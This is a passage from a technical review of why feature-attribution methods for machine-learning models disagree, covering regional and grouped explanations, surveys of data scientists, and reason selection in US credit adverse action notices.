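The penalties may work by simplifying the model. If tying were perfect in the BiLSTM, every internal vector would equal a word embedding, and the classifier would receive only a weighted sum of words without their order. It would have trouble distinguishing "not bad, just long" from "bad, not just long". The actual penalties are much weaker, and the small loss in F1 suggests the models kept most of what they needed. But Jukić and colleagues did not measure whether interactions between words became weaker, so their results don't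 show whether the explanations improved or the model became easier to explain.

### Explaining a replacement model

Suppose that a developer retrains the three-word model for agreement and obtains

$$g(a,b,c) = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.3c$$

For the review with all three words, $g$ outputs 1.3, as the original model does. With an all-zero baseline, the gradient, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all agree on (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Deleting "excellent" lowers $g$'s output to 0.8 but leaves the original model's output at 1.3. If the original model removed a user's post, these scores would mislead a moderator who asks whether that word affected the decision.

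*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives evidence that this problem is common. It makes 93,510 comparisons, over 24 datasets, of the attributions for pairs of models with the same predictions. It finds that models with identical predictions can have dissimilar attributions, and that the difference comes mainly from the type of model, such as linear or tree-based. A network retrained with PEAR keeps its architecture, so its attributions may differ less from those of the original network, but a developer would still have to measure the difference.

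The objection does not apply if the developer deploys the retrained model and explains only that model's decisions. Using a model with fewer interactions is then a reasonable design choice, much like using logistic regression. In a related approach, *EXAGREE* (2024) searches among similarly accurate models for one whose explanations suit the people who will use them.

Other researchers who retrain models evaluate them on measures other than agreement. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) presents a training method called REGEX and evaluates it with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both improved for five attribution methods in most settings, including on texts from a different domain. These measures are more relevant to faithfulness than agreement is, but retraining can also change how a model responds to missing words, which affects both of them. For images, *Localization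 Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that training a classifier to produce explanations that highlight the right object makes the explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

### Separate and joint effects

The alternative to retraining is to find out exactly what the methods disagree about. Functional decomposition does this by writing a model as a constant, plus a separate effect for each feature, plus joint effects for pairs and larger sets:

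$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

Take "The film is not bad" again, with "The film is" fixed in place. The probability of "positive" is 0.50 without "not" and "bad", 0.40 with only "not", 0.04 with only "bad", and 0.80 with both. The constant is 0.50. The separate effect of "not" is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, and that of "bad" is 0.04 − 0.50 = −0.46. These add up to a probability of −0.06, so the joint effect has to supply the remaining 0.86:

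$$0.80 = 0.50 - 0.10 - 0.46 + 0.86$$

The methods use the same four numbers and differ only in who receives the 0.86.

| Method | Treatment of the joint effect | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one word to the baseline | Neither word receives it | −0.10 | −0.46 |
| Shapley values | Each word receives half | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Leave-one-out | Each word receives all of it | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Without a joint effect, the three rows would be identical.

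Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, prove that if three methods common on tabular data use the same reference data and still disagree, the model must have interactions, meaning joint effects of several features. The methods differ in how they treat these effects. Partial dependence, which averages the output over a dataset while holding one feature fixed, uses only the features' separate effects. SHAP splits each joint effect equally among the features involved. Permutation importance, which replaces one feature with values from other examples, counts every joint effect in full.

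### Explaining a model region by region

A model can have strong interactions overall and almost none within part of its input space. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least 0 and $x_2$ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, the methods disagree strongly about $x_1$. On either side of $x_1 = 0$, the model copies a single feature, so the methods agree.

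They find such regions with an FD-Tree, a decision tree that splits the data where doing so most reduces the interactions. They then explain each input by comparing it only with reference data from its own region. In the example, the tree splits at $x_1 = 0.02$, and the methods agree on both sides.

Laberge and colleagues tested FD-Trees on six tabular datasets, with 60 random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Scores tend to be smaller in a small region, which also makes the differences between them smaller, so they used random trees and ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output as controls. The ordinary trees produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more, so the improvement did not come only from shrinking the scores.

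For a random forest trained on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for this dataset split on that feature first. Within the resulting regions, demand peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

The split resolves the disagreement about "working day" because the feature's value is constant within each region. Every method therefore gives it a score of zero there, and its role appears only in the description of the region. The split also changes what each person is compared with. In a dataset on income, the first split for random forests separated married from unmarried people, so the explanation for a married person describes how that person differs from other married people. It does not show whether being married affected the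 prediction. Users also have to read a separate explanation for each region, a drawback Laberge and colleagues accept in exchange for more faithful explanations.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to disagreements caused by dependence between features. When features are dependent, as "New" and "York" are, a method that fills in missing features independently can disagree with one that respects the dependence, even if the model has no interactions. GRANITE can look for regions where the features are nearly independent. On the bicycle data, three levels of splits left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the pair of methods. Some of this reduction may come from smaller scores.

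Herbinger and colleagues say that regions work best when effects change abruptly. A gradual interaction may need many regions, which makes the result hard to read. Both studies use tabular data, where a split such as "working day" has an obvious meaning. For reviews, a developer would first have to find properties that divide texts into equally meaningful regions.

### Merging features that interact

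Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, merge features instead of splitting the dataset. They prove that once features are grouped, interactions between the groups cause the disagreement among attribution methods and among measures of faithfulness. If no such interactions remain, a single explanation is optimal under all the faithfulness measures they consider.

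The condition is that the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group. Features inside a group may interact in any way. If $G_1, \dots, G_m$ are the groups and $x_{G_j}$ contains the features in group $j$, then

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j(x_{G_j})$$

Replacing a group of features with its baseline value then changes the output by the same amount, whatever values the other groups have. That amount is the group's score, and there is no joint effect to divide among the groups.

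The three-word model meets this condition if "excellent" and "superb" form one group and "decent" forms another. Removing the first group lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3, and removing "decent" lowers it to 1.0. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME with any kernel width therefore all give the first group a score of 1.0 and "decent" a score of 0.3 when they remove whole groups. These scores exactly predict the effect of every such removal, so their infidelity is zero.

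Grouping also removes the conflict that per-input selection ran into on this model:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" and "superb" | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| "decent" | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Both measures now prefer the strong words, whereas with single words each measure preferred a different ranking.

The plain gradient still disagrees with the other methods, because it is still zero for both strong words. The group's score also needs a new calculation, since adding up existing scores can give a different answer. For example, the leave-one-out scores of "excellent" and "superb" add up to 0, but their score as a group is 1.0. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2025) studies this kind of conflict for Shapley values and traces it to particular interactions.

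### Finding the groups, and the experiments

For a real model, nobody knows the right groups in advance. The algorithm in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, called AGREED, builds them step by step:

1. Start with every feature in its own group, or with small square patches for an image.
2. For each group, compare the effect of adding it to the baseline with the effect of removing it from the input.
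3. Take the group with the largest squared difference and merge it with the group it interacts with most.
4. Repeat until the total difference falls below a threshold or the desired number of groups remains.

On the three-word model, adding "excellent" or "superb" alone raises the output by 1, while removing just one of them changes nothing. Adding or removing "decent" changes the output by 0.3. The algorithm merges "excellent" and "superb" and then stops.

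The algorithm recovered the known groups in synthetic tables. On a marketing dataset, partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance moved closer together as groups merged, and three measures of unfaithfulness fell towards zero. The algorithm does not use SHAP to find groups, so SHAP's convergence is better evidence than the convergence of the other two methods, whose difference the algorithm minimises. The benefit was larger for a model with mostly pairwise interactions than for boosted trees with deep interactions, where merging a few features leaves many interactions in place.

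For photographs, the algorithm finds new groups for each image and merges only neighbouring patches. Across three image classifiers, its patches gave less disagreement and lower infidelity than a fixed grid or a standard segmentation method with the same average patch size. A fair comparison needs equal sizes because larger patches generally reduce disagreement, whichever method draws them.

Laberge and Ahmad did not run experiments on text. Merging only neighbouring words would work for "not bad" but would keep "excellent" and "superb" apart if they occurred in different sentences. Allowing any two words to merge would solve this, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the length of the text.

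### The detail that grouping removes

A developer can always make the methods agree by merging all the features into one group. If the three words in the example form one group, every method that removes groups gives it a score of 1.3, which is just the prediction minus the baseline. Agreement is therefore informative only if we also know how large the groups are.

Smaller groups lose detail too. Three different models of the strong words can all give the pair a score of 1.0. In the first, either word is enough to raise the output by 1. In the second, both words are necessary, and in the third, each adds 0.5. Deleting "excellent" lowers the output by 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. In their conference slides, Laberge and Ahmad leave open how to interpret a group's contribution.

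Methods can also agree because they share an assumption, such as the choice of baseline. If the baseline already contains "excellent", replacing the group with its baseline value leaves the output at 1.3. Every method that removes groups then gives the strong words a score of 0 and "decent" 0.3, and infidelity measured with the same baseline is still zero. With an empty baseline, the same methods also agree fully, but on scores of 1.0 and 0.3. Grouping settles how to share joint effects, but the scores still depend on the baseline. Methods can also agree because they share a calculation. In the experiments by Jukić and colleagues, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of exactly 1 on the BiLSTM for all four datasets, before any penalty was applied.

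Unlike retraining, grouping describes the model that made the decision. A developer can recover the detail that grouping loses by running that model on every combination of words within a group. For "excellent" and "superb", with "decent" left in the input, the model outputs 1.3 if either or both words are present and 0.3 if neither is. These four runs show that the words are redundant, which a single score per word cannot express. A group of ten words would need 1,024 runs, so this is practical only for small groups.

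## Studies of practitioners and a case from consumer credit

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists, in interviews and a separate online study, how they deal with disagreement between attribution methods run on the same prediction. The figures below come from the 2024 journal version of their paper.

### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 30-minute interviews covered 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services. All used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The table shows what they look at when they compare two explanations.

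| Difference between the two explanations | Interviewees who consider it important |
|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 |
| Opposite signs for a top feature | 19 |
| Different order of the top features | 18 |
| Different relative order of features they care about, such as salary and credit score | 16 |

Krishna and colleagues based their agreement measures on these answers. The interviewees typically read only the top five to ten features. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides a model's output among the features.

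One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted in favour of approval. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. That is a reasonable way to judge the prediction, but it doesn't show which explanation is faithful to the model. If the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the second explanation would be faithful and would reveal the fault.

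### Choosing between two explanations of a risk score

The online study also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by a neural network trained on the COMPAS dataset, which describes criminal defendants using seven features. Each pair showed bar charts for the same defendant from two of six methods. Participants were to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk of reoffending.

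Participants said that the two explanations completely agreed in 4% of cases, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad saw some agreement, and everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients saw some disagreement, as the earlier measurements on COMPAS would suggest. According to the paper's main text, Krishna and colleagues picked defendants to show various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, they took the defendant for whom the two methods' rankings correlated most. If the appendix is right, the methods would typically disagree more than they did in these cases.

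Unless participants saw complete agreement, they then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was one of the two options, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. In 38% of all cases they answered that it depends. Krishna and colleagues found three common reasons for preferring one explanation:

- **The method's reputation (33%).** Participants cited its theory, its stability or how recent it was.
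- **Intuition (32%).** The explanation gave high scores to features that the participant expected to matter, such as the number of earlier offences.
- **The type of data (23%).** Participants considered LIME and SHAP better for tables.

None of these reasons tests whether the explanation reflects the network. Recency can't separate KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which all appeared in 2017. Judging by intuition measures how plausible an explanation seems. Han and colleagues' framework gives some support to the preference for LIME and SHAP on tabular data, because those methods suit binary features, but it favours gradients for continuous features, and COMPAS has both kinds. Practitioners who prefer SHAP still have to choose a version. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as having split into competing formulations.

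Some of the participants who answered "it depends" gave better reasons. One wanted to see the defendant's feature values. Another wrote that the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with a baseline individual or only the model's immediate local behaviour, which is how Integrated Gradients differs from the plain gradient.

The study can't show that anyone chose wrongly, because nobody knew the correct attribution. Participants also had only the charts, so they could not change a feature and watch the output. Their answers show what people prefer when they have little evidence, which may differ from what they would do if they could test the model.

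### Resolving disagreements at work

Krishna and colleagues also asked about participants' own work. Of the 20 who had used explanation methods, 19 answered, and 14 of them had met disagreement. Three of the other five had not really paid attention to the issue. The 14 described how they resolve it:

| Approach | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rules, such as a favourite method or a well-documented software package | 50% | 7 |
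| No clear way | 36% | 5 |
| A measure of faithfulness | 14% | 2 |

Krishna and colleagues report in their introduction that 86% of the study's participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but that is 12 of these 14 people, not of all 25 participants. With so few answers, the true share of people who use personal rules could plausibly be from about a quarter to three quarters.

The sample is also selective, because Krishna and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, whose members are more likely than other data scientists to run several methods and notice conflicts. The study collected 125 responses for 15 pairs of methods, or about eight per pair, which is enough to support the finding that KernelSHAP was popular but not to rank all six methods.

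The two people who turned to a measure followed a common recommendation in the research, but they would still have had to choose among conflicting measures.

### Tools for comparing methods

Silva tries to replace personal preference with a more systematic comparison. A review of existing tools found none that supported evaluating, comparing and selecting attribution methods together, so Silva developed a software library that supports all three for tabular data, using interactive charts. Ten people tried it and reported that the charts gave them enough grounds to choose a method, or to shortlist several for a domain expert to choose from.

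Silva also proposes that developers test first whether the explanations are faithful to the model, then whether they have qualities such as robustness, and finally whether they are useful to people. In this order, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation should fail before any user sees it. However, developers would need a way to resolve conflicts between measures of the same quality, which Silva lists as unfinished work. For example, a developer who applied both comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the three-word model would get stuck at the first step.

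Four experts assessed *Visagreement*, the earlier tool by Silva and colleagues, and found it effective and easy to use. *XALIGN* (2026) proposes another visual comparison, this one of TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models), KernelSHAP and LIME. It divides each feature's values into ranges and colours each range by the average score a method gives it. This can show, for example, that two methods disagree only about high incomes. But because the colours are averages over many people, they can't show which method to use for any one person.

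The evaluations of Silva's library and of *Visagreement* record what users thought of the tools, but do not show whether the tools helped them choose more faithful explanations or make better decisions. Researchers could test this by training a model that demonstrably relies on a planted shortcut, giving some participants one fixed method and others a selection tool or a combined list, and counting how many in each group find the shortcut. Participants would also need examples without a shortcut, because otherwise a tool that made people suspicious of every model would score well.

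### Reasons for refusing a loan

In consumer credit, somebody has to choose an explanation, and the law partly specifies what it must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to test how far a setting can determine the choice of explanation.

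The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". It also forbids leaving out a factor that was a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring faithfulness. In 2025 the regulator withdrew two circulars that had explicitly applied the duty to complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule narrowed another part of Regulation B, but the notification requirements remain.

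The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. The notices should also help applicants correct errors in their records or improve their chances next time.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

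1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. Several measures of past borrowing might form one factor called credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate the Shapley value of each factor for the model's score, here the log-odds of default. An absent factor takes its value from the reference profile. This version of the Shapley value is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
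4. Name the $k$ factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

The fourth step amounts to choosing the notice whose factors have the highest mean B-Shap contribution. To show what this ranking rewards, Shanklin and colleagues prove that it is the same as ranking notices by a correlation. Let $s(x)$ be the applicant's score and $N$ the set of factors named in the notice. Let $D$ be a random group of factors, drawn with the weights that KernelSHAP uses, and let $x_{\setminus D}$ be the application with those factors switched to their reference values. The ranking then follows

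$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

A notice scores well if the predicted risk falls most when the group of factors switched to the reference profile's values includes many that the notice names. This is a legitimate measure of faithfulness, but the lender still has to justify the reference profile and how it switches factors in groups.

### The reference profile

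The choice of reference can change the reasons even in a model without interactions. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of available credit that an applicant uses, and fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 70% of the available credit and has a five-year history.

| Reference profile | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of credit history | Main reason |
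|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant: 30% used, 17 years | 1.6 | 2.4 | Short history |
| Barely approved applicant: 40% used, 6 years | 1.2 | 0.2 | High credit use |

This person seems to need a longer credit history when compared with the strong applicant, but the lender approves people with only one more year of history. Paying down debt would help much more.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting supports a reference close to the cutoff for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

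This support has limits. The rules do not require a reference near the line, since the other official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. Many profiles lie near the line, and the bank's researchers consider the one closest to the applicant. Which one is closest depends on how many points of credit use count as equal to a year of history.

### Joint effects and the choice of reasons

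The legal setting is less helpful when features interact. Shanklin and colleagues consider an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5.

B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, so history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were misreported, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

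Leave-one-out would select history and credit use, because replacing either removes the full 4 points. But an applicant would gain no more from improving both than from improving one. A direct search for the pair of factors whose joint replacement lowers the score most gives a third answer.

| Notice | How the lender chose it | Fall after fixing both | Largest fall after fixing one |
|---|---|---|---|
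| Late payments, inquiries | B-Shap | 5.5 | 3 |
| History, credit use | Leave-one-out | 4 | 4 |
| Credit use, late payments | Search over pairs | 7 | 4 |

History and late payments would work equally well in the search, but an applicant can't lengthen a credit history at will. If this application had missed approval by 3.5 points, correcting credit use alone would have been enough, but correcting only late payments or only inquiries would not.

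Leave-one-out does not work in every case. If the 4-point penalty applied when either history or credit use was poor, leave-one-out would give both a score of zero, as it did with "excellent" and "superb". B-Shap would still give each a score of 2. B-Shap therefore produces the same notice for both models, although the applicant needs only one correction to remove the penalty in the earlier model and two in this one.

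Shanklin and colleagues see an argument for B-Shap because it avoids counting one joint effect in full for several factors. This matters only if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the score, and the rules do not define it that way. A lender does not have to explain how a factor affected the decision, and the official interpretation does not prescribe a single method for selecting reasons. The aim of helping applicants find errors is a reason not to split joint effects, but the either-or penalty shows that this aim is not enough to determine what rule should replace splitting. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

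How features are grouped into factors also affects the result. If the lender treated history and credit use as one factor, that factor would have a B-Shap value of 4 and come first in the notice. As with the feature groups in the previous section, merging the factors avoids dividing their joint effect. But the bank's procedure groups features by what applicants can understand, so factors that interact strongly may remain separate.

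### The incentive to pick a convenient explanation

The rules leave some choices to the lender, whose interests differ from the applicant's. Shanklin and colleagues raise the concern that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are difficult to contest, citing a 2022 paper by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In the example above, a lender that wanted to avoid disputes over its credit-use data could send the B-Shap notice, and every number behind it would be correct.

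Having more methods to choose from makes it easier for a lender to leave a factor out of the notice. Suppose a lender prefers not to mention a certain factor, and each of six methods independently omits it for 30% of applicants. At least one of the six would then omit it for 88% of applicants. Real methods tend to omit a factor for some of the same applicants, so the share would be lower, but the lender could also vary the reference profile and the grouping.

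*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) finds that different methods for generating counterfactuals, the altered inputs that would change a prediction, also disagreed strongly. The paper concludes that a malicious user with several counterfactuals available can include the features they want in an explanation and exclude those they don't.

Per-input selection could make such choices harder to detect. Switching methods for one applicant is suspicious if the lender uses the same method for everyone else, but looks normal if the lender routinely varies the method, unless a fixed rule determines the choice.

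### Declaring the method in advance

A lender could commit to its method before it sees any applications, for instance by filing a description with the regulator. This would prevent it from comparing several notices for one applicant and sending the most convenient one. An auditor with access to the model could rerun the calculation and check that the notice matches. The lender could also declare a rule for choosing a method for each application, as long as the rule leaves no discretion in individual cases.

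The lender would have to declare more than the method's name, because "Shapley values" does not specify the reference profile, the grouping, the number of reasons, or whether the calculation explains the probability or the log-odds. If the method uses random sampling, the lender would also have to fix the random seed. Otherwise, it could rerun the calculation until it got a convenient result. For a small number of factors, an exact calculation avoids this problem.

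Even with a complete declaration, the lender can still choose a convenient method at the start. It could try several on past applications and declare the one that least often produces an awkward factor as a reason. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the method or require the lender to justify its choice and show how the reasons change under the alternatives.

A dishonest lender could also exploit a fixed method. If it knows exactly which altered applications the auditor will examine, it could train its model to behave well on those, like the deceptive models in the tests by Rawal and colleagues. The auditor therefore also needs to test the model on inputs that the lender can't predict.

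Finally, a method declared in advance may still be unsuited to what the applicant needs to know. An honest lender that had committed to B-Shap beforehand would send the same unhelpful notice to the applicant with the incorrect credit-use figure.
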